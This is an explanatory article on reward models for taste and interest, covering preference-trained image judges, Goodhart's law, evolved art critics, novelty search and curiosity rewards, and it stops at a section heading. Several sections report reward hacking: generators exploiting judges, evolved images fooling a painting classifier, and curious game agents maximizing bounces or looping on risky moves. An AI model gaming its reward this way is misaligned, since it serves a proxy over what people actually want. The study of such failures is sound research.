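# Learned judges of beauty, interest and engagement as training signals, and how they fail

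## How a judgment of taste or interest becomes a training signal

Developers of image generators, chatbots, recommender systems and exploring robots often want outputs that people find beautiful, interesting or engaging. Nobody can define these qualities precisely enough to program them, so developers write a formula, or train a model on human reactions, to score each output. They then adjust a second system until its outputs score highly. The formula or model is called a judge, or a learned judge if it is fitted to human data. The quality people want is the target, and the score that stands in for it is the proxy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the best-known version of this method, traces its origin to problems whose goals are hard to specify.

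Arena is a website where people compare the outputs of unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to predict about 5 million of these votes, each between two images, with images from more than 100 models. They then used the judge's score, along with checklist scores for matters such as faithfulness to the prompt, to train two existing image generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4.

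Each vote records a prompt, two images and which image one person preferred, but not why or by how much. Developers accept this because people often find it easier to compare two things than to put a number on one, and they do it more reliably (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts, then took Qwen3.6-27B, a model that accepts text and images, and added a small layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusted the network so that the winning image in each pair tended to get the higher number. The trained judge can then score a single image. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that many image judges are trained and used this way, which compresses several kinds of merit into one number.

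While the generator trains, the judge scores its images in place of human voters. Engineers call a judge in this role a reward model and the generator the policy. In each round of Ban and colleagues' training, the policy produced 24 images for each of 48 prompts, the judge scored all 1,152, and an optimizer changed the policy's weights to make images like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over 150 rounds, the judge scored about 173,000 images with no new human votes.

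The problem in this loop is that the judge learned from votes on images that other models had already made. As the policy changes, its images become less like those, and the judge's scores become extrapolations. Developers can collect new votes, and Lambert reports that preference data work best when they come from the current family of models. But a serious collection effort costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so developers commonly keep the judge fixed while the policy changes.

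### From votes to scores

Most learned judges of this kind rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B equal to A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an item is e raised to the power of its score r, the rule becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

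Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

To train the judge, the developer computes the probability that its current scores assign to each vote and uses the negative logarithm of that probability as the penalty. Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's. The penalty is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. Training lowers the average penalty over all the votes, which moves the gap between the two scores towards the value that matches how often people chose A.

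The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that developers should not read a judge's raw score as an amount of value, and should instead test the judge on comparisons held back from training and on what happens when they use it.

The gap also reflects how consistently people choose, which differs from how much they care, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues. If 95% of voters prefer a landscape without a faint smudge in the corner, and 95% prefer a portrait with five fingers on each hand to one with seven, Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements a gap of about 3, even though the smudge hardly matters and the extra fingers ruin the portrait. Inferring strength of preference from the gap is even less reliable with real datasets, because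 they typically hold one vote per pair and the judge has to estimate the percentage from similar cases.

### Four ways to optimize against a judge

In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n outputs for one prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one. This doesn't change the generator, so the result is always something it could already produce, though a larger n reaches rarer outputs. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the simplest use of an image judge, and Lambert notes that the more expensive tiers of chatbots often use related techniques.

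A second route uses the judge's gradient. An image judge is usually a neural network, so calculus can show how to change each pixel to raise the score. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) carried this calculation back through all the steps by which a generator turns random noise into a picture, and from there into the generator's weights. Each image then yields far more information than a single score. The method needs a differentiable judge, which rules out a person's click or the output of many physical simulations. The usual workaround, described in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), is to train a differentiable model to imitate the original score, which adds a second proxy to the first. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao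 and colleagues (2026) repeat a hypothesis from earlier work that direct access to the gradient makes a judge's errors easier to exploit.

Reinforcement learning needs only the scores. The policy generates outputs with some randomness, the judge scores them, and the update makes outputs above a baseline more likely and outputs below it less likely. The baseline has to fit the prompt: a 4 is high where outputs usually score 2 and low where they usually score 6. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares several outputs for the same prompt with one another. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the version for images:

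advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, so the update strongly favors the last image and discourages the first two. This suits a Bradley–Terry judge, whose scores are meaningful only relative to each other. But when all the images in a group are about equally good, the differences between their scores may be mostly noise, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation amplifies that noise until it counts as much as a real difference in quality. Ban and colleagues' optimizer, DiffusionNFT, also subtracts the group's mean but divides by the spread across the whole batch.

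GRPO was first used on language models, which pick each word at random from known probabilities. It relies on this randomness, but many image generators follow a fixed path from the initial noise to the finished picture. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), Flow-GRPO was the first method to solve this problem, by adding randomness along the path, and since mid-2025 researchers have extended the approach to video, speech and 3D objects.

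Evolutionary selection works on a population of candidates, which may be pictures, designs or the small programs that draw them. The computer makes random variations of these candidates, keeps those that the judge ranks highest, and varies the survivors again. The method needs neither gradients nor known probabilities. Anything that can rank candidates can be the judge, including a person.

Developers who change a generator's weights usually add a brake. They subtract from the score a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the starting model, and they measure the move by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

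objective = average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. An output that has become ten times as likely contributes 2.3 to that average. With β at 0.1, the resulting penalty is 0.23 points, so the change is worthwhile, roughly, only if it raises the score by more than that. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near outputs that resemble the judge's training data.

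This KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, regardless of quality, so it penalizes a real improvement as much as an equally large change that only exploits the judge. It also does little to preserve variety. A policy that drops half of the starting model's output, by probability, and keeps the rest in its old proportions has a KL of only 0.69. In extreme cases, the policy gives nearly the same output for many different inputs, which researchers call mode collapse.

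### Why taste is a harder target than correctness

For some tasks, a short program can judge the output by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against its tests. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish such rule-based rewards from learned reward models and from LLM judges, which are large language models that score or compare outputs. They note that creative work has no clean reward signal and that even human annotators disagree about it substantially. Hong and colleagues likewise call image rewards imperfect proxies that nobody can verify as they would a factual answer. Lambert illustrates the difference with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. Readers can't look up which poem is better, as they could look up who is president of the United States.

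Disagreement among voters does more damage than it may seem to, because votes hide it. If 73% of votes favor image A over image B, every voter might lean mildly towards A and sometimes pick B, or 73% of voters might always choose A while the rest always choose B. Bradley–Terry gives a score gap of 1 in both cases, and a generator that simply maximizes the score will produce A every time. In the second case, more than a quarter of the audience then gets a picture they reliably reject. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise votes cannot reveal such a mixture of tastes, and that rankings of three or more items are needed. It adds that preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, when a different feature decides each comparison. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*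 (2026) describes the resulting judge as a hidden social welfare function, meaning an unstated rule for combining different people's conflicting preferences.

Interest also depends on the observer's past. A plot twist or a striking color scheme may not work on someone who has seen it before, whereas a proof remains just as valid. The standard image judge takes a prompt and an image as input, but not the viewer's history. Lambert notes that human preferences drift with experience, and that annotators' preferences may shift as they label more examples, although the training method treats their votes as independent.

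Optimization makes this worse because it produces repetition, which can make a picture less appealing but doesn't make a correct sum less correct. Suppose voters liked a golden sunset because most of the other pictures had none. The judge learns that golden sunsets score well, and the optimizer puts one in every picture. Each picture may still get a high score, even though the rarity that made the first sunset attractive is gone.

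Economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they want, from revealed preference, what their behavior is taken to show they want. An Arena vote is a stated preference, because voters are asked which output is better. Lambert describes how Midjourney and most other popular image generators show several pictures at once and train on the customer's selection, which is closer to revealed preference. Recommender systems learn from clicks and viewing time. Behavioral data are plentiful and carry real stakes for the user, but developers have to infer preferences from them. Someone may watch an infuriating video to the end and then wish they had never seen it. Lambert cites work in development economics that warns against deriving what people ought to get from what they happen to choose. He also cautions that page-viewing time or a closed tab can mislead when developers do not ask how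 the measurement interacts with the product. Stated preferences can mislead too, since people may misjudge what they will enjoy or give the answer that sounds respectable.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its proxy score in ways that don't improve the target, or that harm it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They proved that, over all possible randomized policies, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can meet this condition only in the trivial case where one of the two is constant. For practical purposes, every imperfect judge of beauty therefore leaves room for some change that raises the score and makes the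 pictures worse, though the theorem doesn't establish whether a given optimizer will find that change.

In overoptimization, score and quality improve together at first, then quality falls while the score keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy can earn excellent scores even on prompts it wasn't trained on, because the problem is in what the score measures.

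In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a regularity found in past data tends to break down once officials use it for control. For a learned judge, the regularity is the correlation between its scores and people's liking, among the kinds of images that people actually compared. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) warns that optimizing a proxy can break its correlation with the true reward and leave the policy worse, by that reward, than it was at the start.

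*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In regressional failure, the proxy is an imprecise measure of the target. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team less able than its height suggests, and the top-scoring image of 24 probably owes part of its score to the judge's error. Extremal failure occurs when optimization goes beyond the range in which the proxy and target were correlated, as when a generator pushes color saturation beyond anything in the voters' images. This failure may not show up under weak optimization. In causal failure, the proxy is correlated with the target but does not cause it. Skilled photographers may favor dramatic light, for example, but adding it to a dull picture does not add their skill. Adversarial failure requires another party with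 its own aims, such as a video maker who works out what a ranking model scores highly and supplies it regardless of what viewers get from it.

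## Evolved art and novelty search

Computational creativity is the study of programs that paint, compose or tell jokes, and of how to assess what they make. Its researchers tried to define creativity long before anyone trained a judge on millions of votes. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, calls an idea or object creative if it is new, surprising and valuable.

Whether an idea counts as new depends on whose earlier ideas it is compared with. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a frayed sleeve. The idea is new to her, which Boden calls psychological creativity, but it isn't historical creativity because Shakespeare had it first. There are also different kinds of surprise. A 100-to-1 outsider winning a horse race is surprising only because it is improbable, and a program can calculate improbability. It is harder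 to calculate how surprising an idea is when it fits a familiar style in a way nobody had noticed, or when it seemed impossible until somebody changed the style's rules.

People find their aesthetic values hard to put into words, different groups hold different ones, and fashions change, so Boden doesn't try to count the meanings of "valuable". Engineers looking for a leak in an oil pipeline can tell a program exactly what counts as success. With evolved pictures, Boden observes, producing the variations is fairly easy, but stating human taste clearly enough for the program to choose among them is hard. Dropping value from the definition of creativity doesn't solve the problem. The survey *Creativity in AI* (2024) explains that many theorists keep it to exclude original nonsense, such as the output of a random process.

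Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, based his criteria on what an observer could measure. The criteria, which *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) summarizes, require rating each output's typicality (how well it fits its genre) and its quality as an example of that genre. They also require a list of the existing works that went into the program, called the "inspiring set". An output is novel if it is untypical and departs from that set.

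Suppose a program writes 100 limericks, and readers find 40 typical and 60 untypical. They rate 30 of the typical ones and 6 of the untypical ones as good, so 75% of the typical limericks are good, and the ratio of good untypical limericks to good typical ones is 6 to 30, or 0.2. A program that reprinted famous limericks would have a high average quality rating, so Ritchie also measures how much of the inspiring set the program has reproduced, and repeats the calculations without those items. All these measures depend on quality ratings that someone else has to supply. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (2026) likewise leaves evaluators to specify criteria for novelty and value for each task.

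### Critics that learned from pictures

In the first evolved art, a person judged the images. Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, bred images from short mathematical expressions that turn each point's coordinates into a color. The computer mutated the expressions, and a viewer chose which images would have offspring. As viewers tire, their choices become less consistent. They also get bored with one type of image and may start choosing whatever looks different.

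Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, trained neural networks of five designs to predict a user's evaluations of evolved images, then used the networks to select images in the user's place. They wanted the system to produce pleasing images like those from the user's own sessions. *Evolving Art*, a later review, describes this as the field's first use of machine learning to score images and says the results fell short of the researchers' expectations.

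Machado, Romero and Manaris (2007) report in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics* that the best network had an error of 0.20 on images outside its training set, compared with 0.24 for random scores drawn to match how often each score occurred in the training data. The network had therefore learned little more than the user's general tendency to give high or low scores. They add that even a perfect imitation of the user would have been of limited use, because all the training images came from earlier sessions and the network would mostly have led evolution back to images the user had already seen.

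Machado and colleagues trained their own critic on a question with a checkable answer, whether a famous artist or the evolutionary program had made an image. They gathered 3,322 works by 14 artists, including Monet, Klee and Picasso, and generated 3,500 random images. A network given 41 numerical measurements of each image learned to tell the two groups apart, misclassifying about 0.6% of the images held back from training. The researchers then bred images, 50 at a time, to maximize the network's confidence that they were paintings. The network classified the best image as a painting from the fourth population on, and scored it above 9 out of 10 from the tenth.

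The evolved images passed because most of the random ones had been either very simple or close to pure noise, while the paintings lay in between. Medium complexity therefore separated the two groups well, and evolution could produce it without producing anything like a painting. Machado and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an example that uses two measurements per image, in which the paintings cluster around (4, 3) and the program's images around (6, 4). A rule that accepts every image with a first measurement of up to 5.5 sorts both groups correctly, but it also accepts an image at (0, 10), which is more than three times as far from the paintings as the program's original images were. The critic had an excellent test score and still failed in this way, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

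After each run, the researchers added its 2,500 or so images to the "not a painting" group and retrained the critic. In all eleven rounds, evolution found new images that the critic accepted. Their style changed from round to round, which the researchers counted as a success because they wanted a system that would change its style. The retrained critic also got better at recognizing the program's work. It accepted only 10% of a separate set of images that students had evolved by hand and submitted to a gallery as their favorites, down from 18% for the first critic, so it improved partly by rejecting more images that people had liked. Its acceptance of 2,000 unfamiliar masterpieces fell from 99.7% to 96.9%.

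Other researchers wrote their critics by hand. Machado and his colleague Amílcar Cardoso started from the idea that people enjoy images that are complex but easy to take in. They estimated both properties from how well two compression methods handled the image, and divided one by the other. They limited each part of the formula before using it in evolution, because the ratio could become enormous as its denominator approached zero. The system then produced a variety of grayscale images that they described as having "arguable aesthetic merit".

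In *Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art*, researchers fitted formulas to individual users by finding the pair of aesthetic measures that best matched each user's selections. They then used those measures to guide evolution, but the users still rarely liked the results. Galanter (2009), in *Complexity, Neuroaesthetics, and Computational Aesthetic Evaluation*, concluded that attempts to automate aesthetic evaluation had mostly failed.

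### Curious agents and the inverted U

Rob Saunders and John Gero modeled curiosity instead of a particular person's taste. They drew on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who proposed that people's pleasure in a stimulus rises with its novelty up to a point and then falls. Familiar things bore people, and very strange ones put them off.

Each of Saunders and Gero's agents bred images much as Sims had and kept a neural map of the types of image it had met. An image's novelty was its distance from the nearest type on the map. The agent calculated interest as a reward for novelty minus a penalty for strangeness, both of which rose with novelty along S-shaped curves. Suppose the curves are standard logistic functions, with the reward running from 0 to 1 and reaching its midpoint at a novelty of 4, and the penalty running from 0 to 1.5 and reaching its midpoint at 8. Interest is then 0.12 at a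 novelty of 2, 0.70 at 6 and −0.32 at 10.

The map adapted to each image, so a type of image that had scored well became familiar and scored lower, and the agent moved on to other types. The critic therefore had a record of what its audience, in this case the agent itself, had already seen, which the standard image judge lacks. The agents also sent one another images and gave credit for interesting ones. Agents with similar preferences for novelty formed cliques, while an agent whose preferred level of novelty was far above or below that of the rest earned little credit.

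The falling side of the curve discourages agents from collecting random static, which usually lies far from everything on the map. But a good image and a dull one get the same score if they are equally unfamiliar, and the programmer decides where the curve peaks. Saunders's thesis, *Curious Design Agents and Artificial Creativity*, acknowledges that people expect creative products to be useful as well as novel, but concentrates on novelty. The agents' scores did not include human reactions. Peter Todd and Gregory Werner, who evolved artificial composers together with artificial critics, warned that such a system "can rapidly evolve its own unconstrained aesthetics".

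### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, instead used novelty to solve problems with a known goal. Evolutionary programs normally select candidates by a fitness score that measures progress towards the goal. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when that score leads the search away from the solution. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around someone's fingers when they pull them apart. To escape, they first have to push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

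Novelty search replaces the fitness score with a measure of how different a candidate's behavior is from earlier behavior. The researcher first chooses a behavior description, a short list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where it stopped. The program runs every candidate and compares its description with those of the current population and of an archive, which stores earlier candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. The candidate's score is its average distance from its k nearest neighbors in this combined group:

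ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i), for i from 1 to k

Here x is the new candidate's behavior, μ_i is its i-th nearest neighbor, and dist is the researcher's chosen measure of difference, which in the maze is the squared straight-line distance. The highest-scoring candidates reproduce with small random changes, and any candidate scoring above a set threshold enters the archive.

Suppose three robots have stopped at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and k is 3. A new robot that stops at (2, 2) has squared distances of 2, 1 and 1 from them, so its novelty is 1.3. Another stops at (6, 2), where the squared distances are 26, 17 and 25 and the novelty is 22.7. If the threshold is 10, only the second robot enters the archive. A later robot that stops at (6, 3) would have scored 25 against the original three. With the archived robot only one unit away, its three nearest squared distances are 1, 20 and 26, and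 its score drops to 15.7. As more robots stop in that area, scores there keep falling, and selection shifts to robots that stop elsewhere. The program uses the goal's location only to decide when to end the search, not to calculate novelty.

### The maze and the walking robot

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot with six sensors for nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. They used NEAT to evolve small neural networks to steer it. NEAT begins with very simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. One version of the experiment selected robots by how close they finished to the goal, another by the novelty of where they finished, and a third at random. The researchers ran each version 40 times on each of two mazes, both with dead ends close to the goal.

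Selection by fitness and novelty search both solved the easier maze in every run, but fitness needed an average of 56,334 trials and novelty 18,274. Random selection solved it in 21 runs. In the harder maze, a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for selection by fitness and 4 for random selection.

A robot that entered the dead end finished near the goal, so it had high fitness. Robots that had begun to follow the right path finished farther away, and selection for fitness eliminated them. Under novelty search, the dead end lost its value once a few robots had stopped there, and a robot that reached any new part of the maze could have offspring that went further. Robots that crashed into the nearest wall ended up where many others had, so the lineages that kept reaching new places were those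 that had learned to steer. Random selection lacked this pressure, which makes its failure a useful control.

The second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. The only input to its network was whether each foot was touching the ground. Almost all early networks make the robot fall, and a fitness score based on distance favors those that fall the farthest. A network that begins to swing its legs rhythmically, which walking requires, may fall sooner and die out. Lehman and Stanley described behavior by the position of the robot's center of mass at each second, so novelty search rewarded new ways of falling until it had found the easy ones.

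Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 meters for those from fitness-based search. The single best novelty walker covered 13.7 meters, and the best fitness walker covered 6.8. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the fitness runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the novelty score used the robot's position as it walked and the fitness score used only the total distance. Lehman and Stanley argue that adding this timing information to the fitness score would have favored a particular style of walking.

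Later experiments support the result for deceptive problems. In the most deceptive maze of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), selection by distance to the goal failed in all 100 runs. Novelty search succeeded in 48, and a variant that rewards departures from predicted behavior succeeded in 67. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley ask whether setting an objective has hidden drawbacks in general, citing novelty search and Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures with no set goal.

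Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better than pursuing a goal. They designed the mazes to be deceptive, and novelty search has no tendency to refine a solution once it has found one. When Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment, novelty alone reached solutions fastest, but a combination of novelty and fitness found more exact ones.

### Who decides what counts as different

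Lehman and Stanley then removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could leave it. Novelty search now solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for fitness-based search. Novelty was scored as before, but robots could now reach unvisited spots most easily by heading off at slightly different angles outside the maze, without learning to navigate walls or corridors.

A long behavior description does not by itself cause this failure. Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times during each run of the enclosed maze, which gave 400 numbers instead of 2, and performance barely changed. They suggest that NEAT helps because it tries simple networks first, and chaotic behavior generally needs complex ones. When they used a very coarse description that divided the maze into only 16 squares, novelty search needed about three times as many trials but still solved the maze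 reliably.

Novelty search did much worse when robots were described by their distance from the goal, solving the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots at equal distances now counted as identical, even if one was stuck in the dead end and the other was on the right path, whereas the grid had merged only robots that finished close together. Lehman and Stanley conclude that a description can leave out a great deal as long as it keeps the intermediate steps towards a solution distinct. To choose such a description, the researcher needs some idea of what those steps might be before the search begins. When Lehman and Stanley described a robot by where it stopped, they had already decided to ignore its route.

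The choice is harder for pictures. If the distance between two black-and-white images of 10,000 pixels is the number of pixels that differ, two screens of random static are about 5,000 apart, and a third is about as far from both. Novelty search could produce static indefinitely at a score close to 5,000. A portrait whose smile differs from an earlier version by 100 pixels would score far lower, although most viewers would find the change more interesting. To prevent this, the researcher has to describe pictures by features that make all static look alike and the two smiles look different, and those features already contain much of the missing theory of taste.

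Even the successful maze searches would eventually have this problem. Lehman and Stanley note that novelty search can keep producing robots that stop in slightly different places long after one has reached the goal. These robots may need increasingly complex networks, but a human observer would still find them underwhelming.

### Adding a standard of value

One remedy is to set a minimal criterion, which Lehman and Stanley compare to nature's requirement that an organism reproduce, however it lives. Candidates that fail it cannot have offspring, and novelty search continues among the rest. In the open maze, a researcher might require every robot to finish inside the original walls, which would rule out the endless variations in the empty space outside. The researcher has to specify only what is unacceptable, which people often find easier than specifying what is best. But somebody has to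 choose the criterion, and a strict one can leave the search with no candidates to start from. It also doesn't rank the candidates that pass.

People can also do some of the selecting. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) uses novelty search to explore and has a human user choose which discoveries to develop. The user again makes the value judgments that Baluja and colleagues had tried to automate, so the user's time and patience again limit the search.

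Quality-diversity methods search for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The researcher chooses a quality score and divides the possible behaviors into a grid, in which each cell holds the best candidate found so far with that type of behavior. The program picks a candidate from the grid, changes it at random, tests the result and finds the cell that matches its behavior. It stores the new candidate there if the cell is empty or if the new candidate scores higher than the current one.

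For example, a grid might sort pictures by complexity and main color. A simple blue picture with a quality of 7 replaces a simple blue one with a quality of 6. A complex red picture with a quality of only 3 is kept if its cell is empty, and its descendants may later score well in other cells. Random static can occupy only the few cells that match its complexity and color, however many versions the program generates. The method protects unpromising intermediate steps, as novelty search does, while still improving each type of picture.

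The researcher chooses the axes, the size of the cells and the quality score, and the choice of axes can lead to surprises. Lehman et al., in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, observe that researchers often learn from evolution's results that they asked for something quite different from what they thought. For example, Antoine Cully, Clune and Mouret used MAP-Elites to collect gaits for a simulated six-legged robot. They sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and expected the cell for no contact to stay empty. The program filled it with a robot that had flipped onto its back and crawled on its elbows. The gait was useful for a robot that might lose the use of its feet, and it also showed that the axes measured foot contact rather than whether the legs supported the robot.

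Distance or speed can serve as the quality score for a walking robot, but pictures need a judge of beauty in every cell, and diversity does not correct that judge's errors. If Machado and colleagues' first critic supplied the score, each cell would tend to fill with the image of its type that the critic most confidently misclassified as a painting.

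## Curiosity rewards and the noisy-TV problem

Novelty search compares each new behavior with an archive of earlier ones, while a curious agent compares the result of each action with a prediction. The agent trains a model to make these predictions and receives the model's error as its reward. Researchers call this reward intrinsic because the agent computes it itself, whereas an extrinsic reward, such as a game score, comes from the task.

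The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this reward in 1991. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write it as:

r_t = ‖θ_t(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖

Here s_t is the agent's situation at step t, a_t is its action, and s_{t+1} is what it observes next. The model θ_t predicts that observation, and the double bars stand for the distance between the prediction and the actual observation. The model then trains on the new observation, so the same event brings a smaller reward next time. Suppose a household robot opens a cupboard and its prediction of the contents is off by 5. By the fourth visit the error may have fallen to 0.5, so the robot will get a larger reward for opening a new cupboard.

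Curiosity rewards matter most when the task rarely gives a reward. An agent whose only reward is one point for finding the exit of a large maze learns nothing until it reaches the exit by accident. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, argues that curiosity also helps with deceptive rewards, like those in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, because a curious learner ignores them while it builds a range of skills.

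### Predicting only what the agent can affect

The simplest method for an agent that sees through a camera is to predict every pixel of the next image. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) point out that this method fails when leaves move in a breeze. The model can't predict where each leaf will be, so its error stays high and the agent keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect anything it does.

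The researchers wanted the model to predict things that the agent controls and things that affect it, such as an approaching car, and to ignore everything else. They trained a network to look at two successive images and work out which action the agent had taken between them. The network first reduces each image to 288 numbers, called features. The position of a leaf says nothing about which button the agent pressed, so training gives the features no reason to record it. Another network, the forward model, takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features. Its error is the reward:

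r_t = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

The features of the next image are φ(s_{t+1}), the forward model's prediction of them is φ̂(s_{t+1}), and the constant η scales the reward.

Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a nine-room map from the video game Doom, where the only extrinsic reward was a point for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, it always learned to find the vest with the curiosity reward and never without it. From about 350 steps away, the agent that predicted features succeeded in 66% of runs and an agent that predicted pixels never succeeded, though each method had only three runs. The researchers then went back to the closer start and covered 40% of the image with white noise. The feature-based agent still got a perfect score, while the pixel-based agent struggled. As a control, they replaced the curiosity reward with random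 numbers, and no agent reached the vest.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the future from the prediction problem altogether. Their method, RND, uses a target network whose weights are random and never change. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers, f(x), that has no particular meaning. A predictor network, f̂, trains to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the agent visits, and the agent's reward is the remaining error:

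r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor has trained on familiar screens, so its error on them is small. Its error is usually larger on an unfamiliar screen, so the reward measures how much the screen differs from the agent's past experience. In principle, a powerful enough optimizer could learn to copy the target network on every input, which would eliminate the reward everywhere. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. The predictor's error on a rarely seen digit stayed high until training included more examples of it, so ordinary training did not generalize that far.

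"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (RND) lists four reasons why a prediction may be wrong: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks the information or capacity it needs, or training has failed to find the best available model. Only the first means that the agent has found something new. RND eliminates randomness as a cause because the target network always gives the same output for the same screen, and it eliminates lack of capacity because the researchers can choose a target that the predictor can imitate.

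### What curious agents learned without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They withheld the score. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can do well in some games just by trying to stay alive. Agents that used Pathak and colleagues' learned features scored higher than random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. Pathak and colleagues' earlier agent had got through just over 30% of the first level.

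Burda and colleagues suggest that this worked because game designers reward progress with new things to see. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Each hit leaves a more complicated arrangement of bricks, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent already knows well. An agent that seeks surprise therefore keeps the ball in play and scores points as a by-product.

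This correlation between surprise and score is a property of the games, and it does not always hold. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play. In Pong, the agent's games grew longer while its score leveled off, because it had learned to maximize bounces rather than win points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, their rallies eventually became so long that the emulator broke down and began cycling through random background colors.

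A curiosity reward can also run out. Pathak and colleagues tested an agent trained on Mario's first level on the third level, where it covered an average distance of 319. When it continued training there with curiosity as its only reward, the distance fell to 98. The agent had reached an obstacle it could not pass and had already learned everything leading up to it. With almost no reward left to guide the updates, its behavior slowly deteriorated, which the researchers compare to boredom.

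RND's best-known result is on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may need hundreds of correct steps to earn the next points. Without access to the score, RND agents consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. When trained on both the game's score and the curiosity bonus, RND averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without the bonus, and the average human score was 4,753. Some of this success came from the rest of the training setup. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses with the same underlying learner and tuned each one on this game. An older bonus based on estimated visit counts matched the newer ones, although the comparison included only RND's bonus and left out other techniques that had been critical to its score.

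Once an RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suspect that such dangerous moments stayed rewarding because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. RND also did little to help with long-term planning. To finish the first level, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors and forgo the immediate points for opening easier ones. RND agents did this only occasionally, by chance.

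### How noise holds a curious agent

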